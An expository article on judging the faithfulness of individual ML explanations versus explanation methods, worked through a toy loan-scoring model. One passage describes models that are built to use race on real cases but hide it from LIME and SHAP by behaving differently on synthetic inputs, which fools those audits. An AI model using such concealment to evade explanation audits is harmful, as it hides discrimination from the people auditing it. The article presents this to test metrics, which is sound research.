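# Evaluating Individual Explanations and Evaluating Explanation Methods

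## What an explanation is and what an explanation method is

In machine learning, an explanation is a statement, list of scores, text or diagram that someone offers as the reason for one output of a model. An explanation method is the procedure that produces explanations. A bank that runs one method over ten thousand loan decisions has one method and ten thousand explanations. It can judge the method by examining its behaviour across many inputs or by proving something about it, but to judge the explanation in one applicant's letter, it has to examine that applicant and that decision. A good result in one evaluation does not guarantee a good result in the other.

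*Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners with direct experience of explanation methods, and 44.1% reported not knowing how to check the quality of an explanation. It also used a language model to review 617 explainability papers from three large machine learning conferences, and found that only 11% contained any formal definition of what explanations should achieve.

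### Notation

A model f takes an input x and returns an output f(x). In the simplest case x is a list of features, such as an applicant's income and payment record, and f(x) is a number. An explanation method is a function too:

e = E(f, x, seed)

An explanation method E takes the model, the input and a random seed, and returns an explanation e. The seed matters because many methods draw random samples, so two runs on the same decision can return different explanations. Settings that a user fixes in advance, such as reference data, are part of E, so changing them gives a different method. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen and colleagues, 2022) uses nearly the same notation, E(f, x), without the seed.

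Authors use different terms for the procedure and its output. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of evaluation metrics, calls the procedure the "explanation" and its output the "explanans". Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning is closer to ordinary usage. Its chapter *Properties of Explanations* defines an explanation method as "an algorithm that generates explanations".

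A single-explanation evaluation assigns a score q(e; f, x) to one explanation of one output. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, write their measure in the same way, as Faith(e; x, s), where s is the model's score for the output in question. A method-level score usually summarises q over a population P of inputs:

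average score of E = mean of q(E(f, x, seed); f, x) over the inputs in P and over seeds

tail share of E = share of cases in P where q(E(f, x, seed); f, x) falls below a threshold t

Two methods can have the same average score but different tail shares. If one method scores 0.8 on every input and another scores 1 on four inputs in five and 0 on the rest, both average 0.8. With a threshold of 0.5, the first method's tail share is 0% and the second's is 20%.

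Some judgements about methods do not summarise q. A theorem can cover every input at once, and some tests alter the model. ROAR, for example, removes features and retrains the model, so Shanklin and colleagues leave it outside their formula.

Four kinds of explanation are common in the literature. A feature attribution gives each input feature a number for its contribution to the output. A rationale marks a subset of the input as the part that mattered, without numbers; people often build one by keeping the highest-scoring features of an attribution. The *Categorization Scheme*, an online catalogue from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), defines a counterfactual explanation as a minimally altered input that leads to a different prediction. A chain of thought is the reasoning a language model writes out before its answer. It fits the notation awkwardly because the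 same model writes both the answer and the explanation, so E and f are not separate programs.

### A lender's risk score

Take an invented lender whose model computes

s = 0.10 + 0.50·(a OR b) + 0.20·c

Here a is 1 for an applicant with low income, b is 1 for a short credit history and c is 1 for a recent missed payment; otherwise each is 0. The term (a OR b) equals 1 when at least one of a and b is 1. A higher score means a riskier applicant. Applicant X has all three problems, (1,1,1). Applicant Y has low income and a missed payment but a long credit history, (1,0,1). Both score 0.80. The baseline, the reference input that represents absent features, is (0,0,0) and scores 0.10. An explanation of either applicant's score therefore has to account for a difference of 0.70.

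Removing one feature at a time and measuring the change in score fails for X. Setting a to 0 leaves the score at 0.80 because b keeps the OR true, and the same happens with b. Only c changes the score, by 0.20, so the remaining 0.50 is unexplained. *Explanation of Prediction Models with ExplainPrediction* (Robnik-Šikonja, 2018) describes this weakness in EXPLAIN, which hides one variable at a time and so misses disjunctions. A related method, IME, considers all subsets of features instead, and its contributions correspond to Shapley values.

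The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a cost among players. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, study a version for models called Baseline Shapley, in which the features are the players. Write v(S) for the model's score when the features in a set S take the applicant's values and all others stay at the baseline. With n features, the value of feature i is

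φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The factorial weights amount to an average over orderings. Put the features in a random order, switch them one by one from the baseline to the applicant's values, and record how much the score moves when i switches. Three features have six orders:

| Order of switching | X: a | X: b | X: c | Y: a | Y: b | Y: c |
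|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 0.50 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.20 |
| a, c, b | 0.50 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.20 |
| b, a, c | 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.20 |
| b, c, a | 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.20 |
| c, a, b | 0.50 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.20 |
| c, b, a | 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.20 |

For X, whichever of a and b is switched earlier gets all of the 0.50, and each is switched before the other in three of the six orders. For Y, b already equals its baseline value, so switching it changes nothing and a gets the 0.50 in every order. The same method therefore gives different explanations for two applicants with the same score.

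Something close to this exists in lending. US law requires a creditor who refuses an application to state the "principal reasons". Shanklin and colleagues analyse a procedure from researchers at the bank Wells Fargo. It groups related features into factors, computes Baseline Shapley against an approved reference profile (on log-odds rather than the raw score) and names the factors with the largest contributions. A lender that applied the same rule to the toy score and gave two reasons per letter would cite low income and short credit history to X, and low income and the missed payment to Y. X should not read the letter as advice on what to fix, because a higher income alone would leave X's score at 0.80, although it would lower Y's to 0.30. A counterfactual explanation would show X that income and credit history have to change together.

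Defenders of Shapley values usually appeal to axioms about the method. *The Explanation Game* (2019) lists four. Dummy requires that a player who can contribute nothing gets zero. Symmetry requires that players who always contribute equally get equal shares. Efficiency requires that the shares add up to the total. Linearity requires that the values for a weighted sum of two games are the same weighted sum of the two games' values. Anyone holding X's explanation can check efficiency by addition, since 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.20 = 0.70. They can't check linearity from that explanation alone, because linearity relates the explanations of several models. Baseline Shapley satisfies efficiency on every input, so efficiency holds for each explanation, whereas a method's average score need not match the score of any particular explanation.

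However, the axioms leave many choices open. Sundararajan and Najmi show that different Shapley methods give very different results because they treat absent features differently. One variant replaces an absent feature with an average over data points that match the input on the features still present. In one of their examples, the model is y², which does not depend on x, yet this variant gives x half of the credit because the unusual values of x and y occur together in the data. On a diabetes model that ignored seven of its ten features, the variant gave those seven non-zero attributions, while Baseline Shapley gave them zero.

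Baseline Shapley also has a weakness, which is that its values depend on the choice of baseline. If X is compared with an applicant whose only problem is a short credit history, (0,1,0), who scores 0.60, the three values become 0, 0 and 0.20, even though the model and X are unchanged. *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (2022) cautions that neither zeros nor the feature averages are always a good baseline.

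### Properties of methods, properties of explanations

In 2018 Marko Robnik-Šikonja and Marko Bohanec listed the properties of explanation methods separately from those of individual explanations. Molnar's textbook reproduces both lists in its current chapter *Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*. The list for methods has four properties. Expressive power is the form of explanation the method can generate, such as rules, decision trees, weighted sums or ordinary language. Translucency is how much the method relies on looking inside the model, for instance at its parameters. Portability is the range of models the method works with. Algorithmic complexity is the amount of computation the method needs.

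The list for individual explanations is longer. The right-hand column below adds what an evaluator would need in order to judge each property.

| Property | Meaning | Needed to judge it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How well the explanation predicts unseen data | One explanation, data with known outcomes |
| Fidelity | How well it approximates the model's prediction | One explanation, the model |
| Consistency | How much explanations differ between models that make similar predictions | The method, at least two models |
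| Stability | How similar explanations are for similar inputs | The method, one model, several inputs |
| Comprehensibility | How well people understand it | One explanation, an audience |
| Certainty | Whether it reflects the model's confidence | One explanation, the model's confidence |
| Degree of importance | Whether it shows which parts matter most | One explanation, the model |
| Novelty | Whether it reflects that the input lies far from the training data | One explanation, the training data |
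| Representativeness | How many instances it covers | One explanation, a set of instances |

The four method properties do not apply to individual explanations. For example, X's three numbers cannot be more or less portable. Dembinsky and colleagues looked for metrics but found none for portability, and they treat it as a descriptive property of the method. Subhash and colleagues add homogeneity, which means that a property such as fidelity is the same for different subgroups of people. Assessing it also requires many explanations.

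Stability and consistency do not fit well in the list for individual explanations. No one can tell from the numbers 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20 alone whether they are stable. An evaluator has to run E again on a neighbouring applicant, so stability at X is a property of how the method behaves near X. Consistency has a further problem. In the 2025 preprint of their survey, Dembinsky and colleagues do not count agreement between models as a virtue, because two models can reach similar predictions by different reasoning and should then get different explanations. They also drop accuracy from their criteria because it measures the underlying model, and novelty and certainty because they regard these as explanations in their own right.

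Fidelity is a clear example of a property of individual explanations that is usually reported as an average. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses a typical procedure. For one input, the score is 1 if leaving out the k most important portions changes the model's prediction, and 0 if it does not. The procedure averages these scores over values of k, then over the whole dataset. A results table reports only the final average, not the scores of individual explanations.

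### Faithfulness and plausibility

Most recent work calls fidelity "faithfulness". *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing the explanation is to people.

Authors differ somewhat on what a faithful explanation has to match. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey of explainable language models, refers to the model's internal reasoning, whereas Shanklin and colleagues refer to its behaviour for a particular input. The lender could compute (a OR b) with a rule or with the arithmetic a + b − ab, and every applicant would get the same score either way. An explanation that is faithful to one program is also faithful to the other if the standard is behaviour, but it may not be if the standard is internal reasoning. In practice,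 the standard is usually behaviour because it is easier to test. All eight faithfulness metrics that Shanklin and colleagues reconstruct use nothing from the model except its scores on the original input and on altered ones.

Suppose the lender had told X in its letter that the missed payment was the main reason. A loan officer might well find this convincing, since a missed payment is an obvious warning sign. The explanation would be plausible but unfaithful, because c accounts for only 0.20 of the 0.70. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending with an explanation and takes it for the model's actual reasoning. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in that setting.

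They conclude that human judgement of an explanation's quality should not be used to test faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Dembinsky and colleagues make a related point with a heatmap for an image that a model has labelled a bird. If the heatmap highlights a strange region, either the model relied on something strange or the explanation method failed, and inspecting the heatmap cannot show which.

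Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any method will be faithful for every input. An explanation simplifies, so it loses information, and for some inputs it will differ from what the model did. Critics can therefore always find a counterexample and call the method unfaithful, which Jacovi and Goldberg consider unproductive. They would rather measure faithfulness by degree, including for single inputs. If an evaluator can say with some confidence that the explanation of one decision is faithful, people can use it for that decision even though the method fails on other inputs.

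### How the metrics are catalogued

The survey by Dembinsky and colleagues is the largest inventory of such tests and covers metrics that need no human participants. They reviewed 1,459 papers, kept 362 that proposed a metric or a variant of one, and merged the metrics into 41 groups. They label each group by the type of explanation it suits and by which of seven qualities it measures: parsimony, plausibility, coverage, fidelity, continuity (similar inputs get similar explanations), consistency (repeated runs give the same explanation) and efficiency. More groups measure fidelity than any other quality, 18 directly and three in part. Only two groups have direct support in the literature for use on natural-language explanations, while 25 apply to feature attributions.

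No label in the scheme separates metrics for methods from metrics for single explanations. The authors cover both on purpose, since most metrics can reach a method only through its outputs. Their third label, contextuality, comes closest. It records how deeply a metric intervenes, on five levels:

- Level I looks only at the explanation and the input (13 groups).
- Level II also observes the model's outputs or internal activations (13).
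- Level III changes the input (7).
- Level IV changes the model, for example by retraining it (6).
- Level V needs special data or a specially built model (2).

Dembinsky and colleagues hold that only metrics from levels I to III provide information about explanations in the setting where people use them, while levels IV and V serve to benchmark methods. Levels I to III contain 33 of the 41 groups of metrics, which could therefore be relevant to X's letter. Fewer than 33 can be applied to the letter alone, because some, such as the one for continuity between neighbouring inputs, require rerunning the method.

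The approach with the most original proposals (119 sources) is at level V. It compares explanations with a supposed right answer, which researchers either build into synthetic data or collect from human annotators. No such answer exists for a real applicant. Dembinsky and colleagues add that comparisons with human annotations tend to measure plausibility rather than fidelity, because a model may not reason the way the annotators do.

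## Testing whether one explanation is faithful

No one knows the right explanation for a real applicant, but the lender can change details of X's application, run the model again and check whether the scores change as the explanation implies. Most faithfulness metrics for single explanations work this way. They differ in which details they change and what they take the explanation to imply, so two metrics can disagree about whether X's explanation is faithful.

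### Four metrics and one applicant

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, defined infidelity as a prediction error:

infidelity = mean of [ φ·I − ( s(x) − s(x − I) ) ]² over changes I

Here φ is the list of attributions, s is the model's score, and I is a change to the input, drawn from a distribution the evaluator chooses. The product φ·I multiplies each attribution by the change in its feature and adds up the results. X's features all equal 1, so if the change sets some of them to the baseline, φ·I is the sum of those features' attributions. The evaluator treats the attributions as predictions of how far the score will fall. Lower values of the measure are better, and 0 is perfect.

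Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, proposed a looser standard, now usually called faithfulness correlation:

faithfulness correlation = corr( Σ φᵢ over i in S , s(x) − s(x with S at the baseline) ) over sets S of n features

On this reading, the explanation implies only that sets with larger total attributions produce larger drops in the score. If every number in Y's explanation were ten times too large, its correlation would not change, but its infidelity would be much worse.

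The other two metrics apply to rationales. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, assembled seven text datasets in which people had marked the passages that support each answer. For a rationale R and the model's probability s for the class it predicted, they defined

comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

High comprehensiveness is good because it means the prediction depended on the marked words, and low sufficiency is good because it means those words were enough for the prediction. DeYoung and colleagues said that how to measure faithfulness was an open question, and they did not claim that these metrics were the best.

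All four are easy to work out for the lender. Removing one feature at a time lowers X's score by 0, 0 and 0.20. X's Shapley values are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20, so the feature with the smallest attribution causes the only drop, and the faithfulness correlation is −1. For Y, the drops are 0.50, 0 and 0.20, which are exactly Y's Shapley values, and the correlation is +1. The same explanation method therefore gets the worst possible result on one applicant and the best possible result on the other. (With three features the coefficient jumps to extremes easily. Real models give less tidy numbers.)

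Removing two features at a time is worth trying before anyone withdraws X's letter. Removing a and b together lowers the score by 0.50, and removing either of them with c lowers it by 0.20. The attributions for these pairs sum to 0.50, 0.45 and 0.45, so the correlation between the sums and the drops is now +1. The table compares X's Shapley values with a rival explanation, (0, 0, 0.20), which lists the drop in score when each feature is removed alone.

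| Features removed together | Infidelity: Shapley | Infidelity: rival | Correlation: Shapley | Correlation: rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.042 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Two | 0.042 | 0.083 | +1 | −1 |
| Three | 0 | 0.25 | undefined | undefined |

The rival explanation gets a perfect score if the evaluator removes one feature at a time, even though it leaves 0.50 of the 0.70 unexplained. Removing all the features at once gives the Shapley values the perfect score instead.

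Yeh and colleagues proved several general results of this kind. If the changes remove single features, the explanation with the lowest infidelity lists how much the score drops when each feature is removed alone. If the changes are very small changes to one feature, it is the gradient, meaning the rate at which the score responds to each feature. If the changes remove random sets of features, with a particular weight for each set size, it is the Shapley values. The evaluator's choice of distribution over changes therefore largely determines which method scores best.

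Rationales for X show a similar reversal:

| Rationale | Score without it | Comprehensiveness | Score with it alone | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a} low income | 0.80 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| {c} missed payment | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| {a, b} income and history | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| {a, c} income and missed payment | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 |

A rationale that marked all three features would get the best possible result on both metrics, so only rationales of equal length are worth comparing. Among single reasons, low income does better on sufficiency and the missed payment does better on comprehensiveness. Under the Shapley rule, the lender's letter would name income and credit history. That pair scores best among pairs on comprehensiveness, but it does worse on sufficiency than income and the missed payment.

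### Are the metrics measuring different things?

Shanklin and colleagues offer an explanation for such reversals. They first proved that reversals can occur even when the model is not unusual. They constructed a score over four features that never falls when a feature is added, along with three attribution lists for the same output. The first list ranks best on infidelity, the second on sufficiency, and the third on comprehensiveness.

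They then split each metric into three choices, which together they call a faithfulness specification. The evaluator chooses which altered inputs to compare with the original, how to assess the model's response to each one, and how to combine the assessments into a single number.

| Metric | Comparisons | Assessment | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Inputs changed at random | Squared gap between predicted and actual drop | Mean |
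| Faithfulness correlation | Inputs with n features at the baseline | Actual drop, paired with the sum of attributions | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | The input without the rationale | Size of the drop (large is good) | Mean of one value |
| Sufficiency | The rationale alone | Size of the drop (small is good) | Mean of one value |

Their explanation for the disagreement is that faithfulness is a kind of accuracy, and accuracy can only be checked against a definite claim. A marked set of words is too ambiguous to check, because it could mean that the prediction depended on those words or that they were enough to produce it. A list of attributions could be a set of predicted drops in the model's output, a ranking, or just a way to pick the top few features. The general requirement of faithfulness doesn't specify which claim to test, so each metric relies on its own interpretation.

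If that is right, more measurement won't settle whether {a} or {c} is the reason for X's score. The lender has to decide what the letter is for, and Shanklin and colleagues work through that decision for the refusal notices that US law requires. They reject two other diagnoses. One is that researchers hold rival conceptions of faithfulness, as they do of fairness. The other is that the metrics are noisy measures of a single quantity, in which case better metrics would converge.

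The argument against attributing the metrics' disagreement to noise is convincing for the lender's model, because every number in the tables above is exact and the metrics still disagree. The argument against attributing it to rival conceptions of faithfulness is weaker. Shanklin and colleagues take the metrics' common reliance on the model's scores as evidence of a shared standard, but their framework only admits metrics that rely on those scores. It would exclude a metric based on the view that a faithful explanation has to match the model's internal computation.

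Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, take a much harder line, which is that many existing metrics are wrong. They propose three principles for judging feature attributions:

- Local contextualization: when the input changes, a metric should not always keep preferring the same explanation.
- Model relativism: the same holds when the model changes.
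- On-manifold evaluation: the score of an explanation should not depend on how the model behaves on inputs unlike the real data. (The "manifold" is the region where real data lie.)

They argue that metrics based on a supposed right answer violate the first two. For a linear model, a common benchmark takes the model's coefficients as the right explanation for every input. Several metrics then check only whether an explanation ranks the features in the right order. With two features, an explanation gets the same score whether the true coefficients are 0.99 and 0.01 or 0.99 and 0.98, although the second feature is nearly irrelevant in one model and nearly as important as the first in the other.

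Metrics that perturb the input break the third principle because each choice of perturbation has a method that is optimal for it by construction. Yeh and colleagues, who proved this, saw it as a strength because it unified many methods under one measure, but Rawal and colleagues consider it a bias because the metric repeats the assumptions of the method it is supposed to test.

### Inputs that no applicant could have

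The lender's three features can occur in any combination, so deleting any of them still describes a possible applicant. Suppose the model also used the number of missed payments and the months since the last one. Setting missed payments to 0 while leaving the months at 3 would describe an applicant who cannot exist. The training data contained no such case, so the model's score for it may be close to arbitrary, but a deletion metric would still count the change in score as evidence about the explanation.

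Text and images have the same problem. A review with its key words cut out is no longer a normal review. Yeh and colleagues note that deleting scattered pixels removes very little information because it can be inferred from the surrounding pixels, so they delete square patches instead. The choice of replacement value also matters. Bhatt and colleagues list three suggestions from earlier work: an input on which the model's output is near zero, the average of the training data, or a replacement learned by a generative model. Retraining the model on inputs with features deleted would make such inputs familiar, but it would also produce a different model from the one that scored the applicant.

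A dishonest developer can exploit the difference between real and synthetic inputs to hide discrimination. In 2019, Dylan Slack and colleagues built models that use a protected attribute such as race to decide real cases, but don't use it on the synthetic inputs that the popular explanation methods LIME and SHAP rely on. LIME fits a simple linear model to the outputs around an input, and SHAP estimates Shapley values. For these models, both methods rank a harmless "foil" feature as the most important.

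Rawal and colleagues used these models to test metrics, because the right answer is known. They compared true explanations, which named the protected attribute, with false ones, which named a foil, over ten combinations of dataset and attack. One metric, PGI, measures how much the output changes when noise is added to the features ranked most important. It did not rank the true explanations above the false ones in three of the ten combinations. PGU, which adds noise to the features ranked least important, failed in seven. For one model of German credit data, PGI gave the true explanations an average of 0.032 and the false ones 0.148. This is hard to describe as a difference of specification, because the developer had built the model to use the protected attribute.

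Their own metric, AXE, avoids synthetic inputs altogether. For one explanation it works as follows:

1. Take the n features with the largest attributions, ignoring sign.
2. Find the k real data points that are closest to the input on those features alone.
3. Use the model's outputs for these neighbours to predict its output for the input. The better the prediction, the higher the score.

AXE assumes that if a feature drives the model's decisions, cases that are alike on that feature should get the same decision. It scored the true explanations higher than the false ones in all ten comparisons. In the German credit case above, the true explanations averaged 1.0 and the false ones 0.68. These averages clearly separate the two groups, but they are less reassuring for a single explanation, because an average of 0.68 means that many false explanations must have scored well individually.

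AXE's design also prevents it from showing which of two features a model uses when they always occur together in the data. Suppose that in the lender's records every low-income applicant rents and nobody else does, and that the model receives renting status but ignores it. An explanation that names renting picks out the same neighbours as one that names low income, so both get the same AXE score, although the first is false. Changing the applicant from renter to owner and rerunning the model would expose the false explanation, but the third principle rules out this input because the data contain no low-income owners. Any other input that separated the two features would be unrealistic too.

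The two positions are therefore closer than they look. AXE tests whether an explanation identifies the features that predict the model's outputs among real cases, while deletion metrics test whether it identifies what the model responds to. On Shanklin and colleagues' view, that part of the dispute is a choice of specification. The fooled metrics are a separate problem, which their account allows for, since they accept that unrealistic inputs can distort a measurement even after everyone has agreed on what to measure.

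### Sampling noise

The lender's model has three features, so the evaluator can try every deletion. A model with 20 features has 184,756 sets of ten, and changes made by adding random noise cannot all be listed. Evaluators therefore draw a sample, which is called Monte Carlo estimation, and the score varies between runs. Bhatt and colleagues warn that their own sampled estimate of faithfulness may be inaccurate for this reason.

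Iselborn, Dembinsky and colleagues (2025), in *The Directed Prediction Change*, measured how much infidelity scores vary with random sampling, using a classifier of skin lesion images. They drew between 20 and 640 random changes per image and repeated each draw 64 times. With few samples, the scores varied so much relative to the differences between explanation methods that the methods were hard to tell apart. They set 640 model evaluations per image as the requirement for a reliable score.

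Their alternative starts from an older deterministic test called Prediction Change, which replaces features with baseline values one at a time, in order of attribution, and records the change in the score at each step. This suits attributions that compare the input with a baseline, like Shapley values, but not local attributions such as the gradient, where a positive number means that raising the feature a little would raise the score. Replacing a feature with its baseline may raise or lower the feature's value, and Prediction Change does not account for the direction. On linear models it ranked the gradient barely above random numbers, even though the gradient correctly explains a linear model's behaviour.

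Directed Prediction Change (DPC) multiplies each step by two signs:

DPC at step t = sign(attribution of feature i) × sign(change in feature i) × (score after the step − score before it)

When the baseline replaces a feature with a positive attribution, the product is positive if the feature's value and the score both fall or both rise. The sign therefore shows whether the score moved in the direction the attribution implied. Iselborn and colleagues replace features from most to least important and then in reverse order, with 20 steps each way, and report a weighted area between the two curves. This takes 40 model evaluations instead of 640. On their image data, the average running time fell from 4,925 to 594 seconds, and repeated runs give the same answer.

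Repeatability helps an auditor who has to defend a score, but a repeatable score can still be wrong. Iselborn and colleagues argue that DPC measures the same property as infidelity, but their evidence is mixed. Low infidelity and high DPC are both good, so if the two measures agreed, their correlation would be near −1. Across most methods it ranged from −0.42 to −0.71, depending on the dataset and model. Across different settings of LIME, it was −0.83 for a linear model of credit data, but a neural network trained on the same data showed strong disagreement, with a correlation of +0.70. They attribute the disagreement to faults in infidelity, whose values barely differed between many of the settings. They may be right, but this is difficult to confirm without a known correct explanation. DPC also replaces features with a baseline, so the problem of unrealistic inputs remains.

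### Claims that the model itself can settle

Much of this trouble comes from explanations that do not make a definite claim, but some explanations do. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026) calls a claim directly model-verifiable if running the model on some concrete input determines whether the claim is true. If the lender refuses everyone who scores above 0.50, "With a higher income alone, X would have been accepted" is directly model-verifiable, and one run shows that it is false because the score stays at 0.80. By contrast, testing "Low income contributed 0.25" with eight runs, one for every combination of features, would confirm that 0.25 is the correct Shapley value, but not that Shapley values are the right way to divide the credit.

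Kim and colleagues apply the idea to systems in which a language model picks explanation tools, runs them and writes up the results for a user. Such text is fluent whether or not it is true. Their system, FAX, breaks the draft into separate claims and tests the doubtful ones on the model being explained, with up to three tool calls per claim. In one example, the model is an agent playing Crafter, a survival game, and one claim in the draft is that the agent made a stone pickaxe to get iron. FAX can remove the iron from the game state and run the agent again. If the agent still makes the pickaxe, FAX deletes or rewrites the claim. If the result is ambiguous, FAX can keep the claim only with a warning.

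To score each explanation, the researchers used a language model a second time to turn it into five predictions about what the agent would do in edited game states, then ran the agent to check them. Over 41 scenarios, 46% of the predictions from FAX explanations were correct, against 20% for the best alternative. A version that reflected on its draft without testing anything reached 18%, so the improvement did not come from rewriting. However, FAX may be especially good at this kind of question, because it also checks its claims by editing game states and rerunning the agent. The study also had no control in which another system got the same number of extra model runs without using them to test particular claims. More than half of the predictions drawn from FAX's checked explanations failed, which suggests that checking a few claims in an explanation does not make all of it a reliable guide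 to the model.

Counterfactual explanations are the simplest verifiable claims. "With a higher income and a longer credit history, X would have been accepted" can be checked with one run of the model: (0,0,1) scores 0.30, so the claim is true. Kim and colleagues point out that this does not make the change the unique cause of the decision or show that it would work for anyone else. If the lender's cut-off were raised to 0.65, a second counterfactual with no features in common with the first would also be true for X, because clearing the missed payment alone brings the score down to 0.60. The check also does not establish that the applicant could make the change.

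### Anchors

An anchor is a rule that holds for the input and nearly fixes the model's output. For X, "low income" is a candidate, and it amounts to the claim that applicants with low income are almost always refused, whatever their other features. One run cannot settle this because the claim covers many inputs. Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced the method, and *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), an early version of it, already contains the central quantity:

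precision(A) = probability that f(z) = f(x), for z drawn at random from inputs that satisfy rule A

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey, gives the guarantee as a precision of at least 1 − δ. In practice the precision has to be estimated, so a second probability enters. *MAnchors* (2025) states the full condition:

P( precision(A) ≥ τ ) ≥ 1 − δ

Here τ is the required precision, say 0.95, and δ is the accepted risk that the estimate is misleading (the two papers use δ differently). Among the rules that meet the condition, the method looks for the one that applies to the most inputs, which is the one with the greatest coverage.

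For a text classifier the procedure runs roughly as follows, according to *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023):

1. Pick a candidate rule, for example that the words "not" and "good" are present.
2. Make altered copies of the text. Keep the words in the rule and replace each other word with probability 1/2, independently.
3. Run the classifier on every copy. The share of copies that keep the original label is the estimated precision.
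4. Repeat for other candidates. There are usually too many to test them all, so the default software uses an algorithm called KL-LUCB, which keeps a confidence interval for each candidate and spends further samples where the intervals are too close to call.
5. Return the rule with the greatest coverage among those whose precision is high enough.

Hoeffding's inequality, which *Nothing Else Matters* used to compare candidates, can also be used to calculate how many samples one rule needs. The chance that an estimate from n samples exceeds the true precision by t or more is at most exp(−2nt²). If the required precision is 0.95 and every sample agrees with the original output, the estimate is 1 and t is 0.05, so keeping the risk at 5% takes 600 samples. This is more than necessary, because a rule with a true precision below 0.95 would produce n agreements in a row with a probability below 0.95ⁿ,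 which drops under 5% at n = 59. Both numbers are for a single rule fixed in advance. A search over hundreds of rules will turn up some that look good by luck, so an auditor should test the final rule on fresh samples.

Suppose the lender uses its original cut-off of 0.50, and the sampler resets each feature outside the rule to the baseline with probability 1/2. "Low income" then has a precision of 1, because the score never falls below 0.60. "Missed payment" has a precision of 0.75, because the lender still refuses X unless the sampler resets both income and credit history. But the empty rule, which fixes nothing, also has a precision of 0.75, so the missed payment contributes nothing to the refusal.

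A rule's precision depends on the sampler. If the sampler kept low income and short credit history with probability 0.8 each, the precision of "missed payment" would rise to 0.96 and the rule would pass a threshold of 0.95, even though the missed payment had nothing to do with the refusal. Anchors would reject the rule because the empty rule also passes and has greater coverage, but someone who checked only the precision of the rule in the letter would miss the problem. Passing the check shows, at a stated confidence, that an anchor is precise enough across the sampler's population, but some exceptions may lie among the real applicants who most resemble X.

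### Formally sufficient reasons

Researchers who apply automated reasoning to machine learning remove the sampler. An abductive explanation, also called a sufficient reason, is a set S of features such that

f(z) = f(x) for every possible input z that agrees with x on S

and no feature can be dropped from S without breaking the guarantee. It is a rule with a precision of exactly 1 under any sampler.

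A simple procedure for finding an abductive explanation starts with all features fixed and tries to free them one at a time, keeping a feature fixed only if freeing it would allow a different decision. For X and a cut-off of 0.50, freeing income first leaves the score at 0.80, because b and c are still fixed. Credit history must then stay fixed, because an applicant with the missed payment but neither a nor b scores 0.30 and is accepted. Freeing the missed payment leaves only b fixed, and the score still cannot fall below 0.60. The short credit history therefore guarantees refusal, so {b} is an abductive explanation. Starting with credit history instead gives {a}. The missed payment is in neither explanation, although its Shapley value is 0.20. With a cut-off of 0.65, the explanations become {a, c} and {b, c}, which both include the missed payment.

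The guarantee can be hard to check because it covers every possible combination of values for the remaining features. If a model has 100 yes-or-no features and the explanation fixes ten, 2⁹⁰ inputs remain, about 10²⁷. Solvers can often reason about these inputs without listing them, and for some models, such as a single decision tree, the check is quick. For neural networks in general, the check is coNP-complete. One counterexample is enough to refute the guarantee, but no known algorithm can confirm it efficiently in every case. The procedure above needs one such check per feature. It returns a set from which no feature can be dropped, but a smaller set may exist, and finding the smallest is harder still.

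The explanations can also be long. The worst case is a model that outputs whether the number of 1s in its input is odd. Its explanations must fix every feature, because flipping any one changes the output. Image classifiers are less extreme, but a guarantee that covers every possible combination of the remaining pixels can require fixing a large part of the picture. Most of those combinations look like noise, so unrealistic inputs are a problem here too. The explanation gets longer to rule out cases that no one will ever submit. Restricting the guarantee to plausible inputs shortens the explanations, but then someone has to define what is plausible.

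Even a proof that an explanation is correct covers only the model's outputs, not how the model computes them. It also does not justify choosing one correct explanation over another. For example, {a} and {b} are both correct for X, and a lender that would rather not discuss income could cite short credit history in its letter whenever both explanations are correct. Each letter would pass the check, and only someone who compared many letters would notice the pattern.

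## Testing whether a method is faithful

A lender that plans to send ten thousand letters has to choose an explanation method before it has any letters to check, so it needs evidence about the method itself. Researchers have collected such evidence by scrambling the model, retraining it on altered data, building models whose workings they already know, and proving theorems.

### Randomisation checks

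Much of this work concerns image classifiers, whose feature attributions people display as heatmaps called saliency maps. A neural network stores what it has learned in its parameters, so a method that explains what the network learned should produce a different map when the parameters change. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, turned this into a test:

1. Compute the saliency map for a trained network.
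2. Replace the parameters of the layer nearest the output with random numbers and compute the map again.
3. Continue layer by layer until the whole network is random.
4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original.

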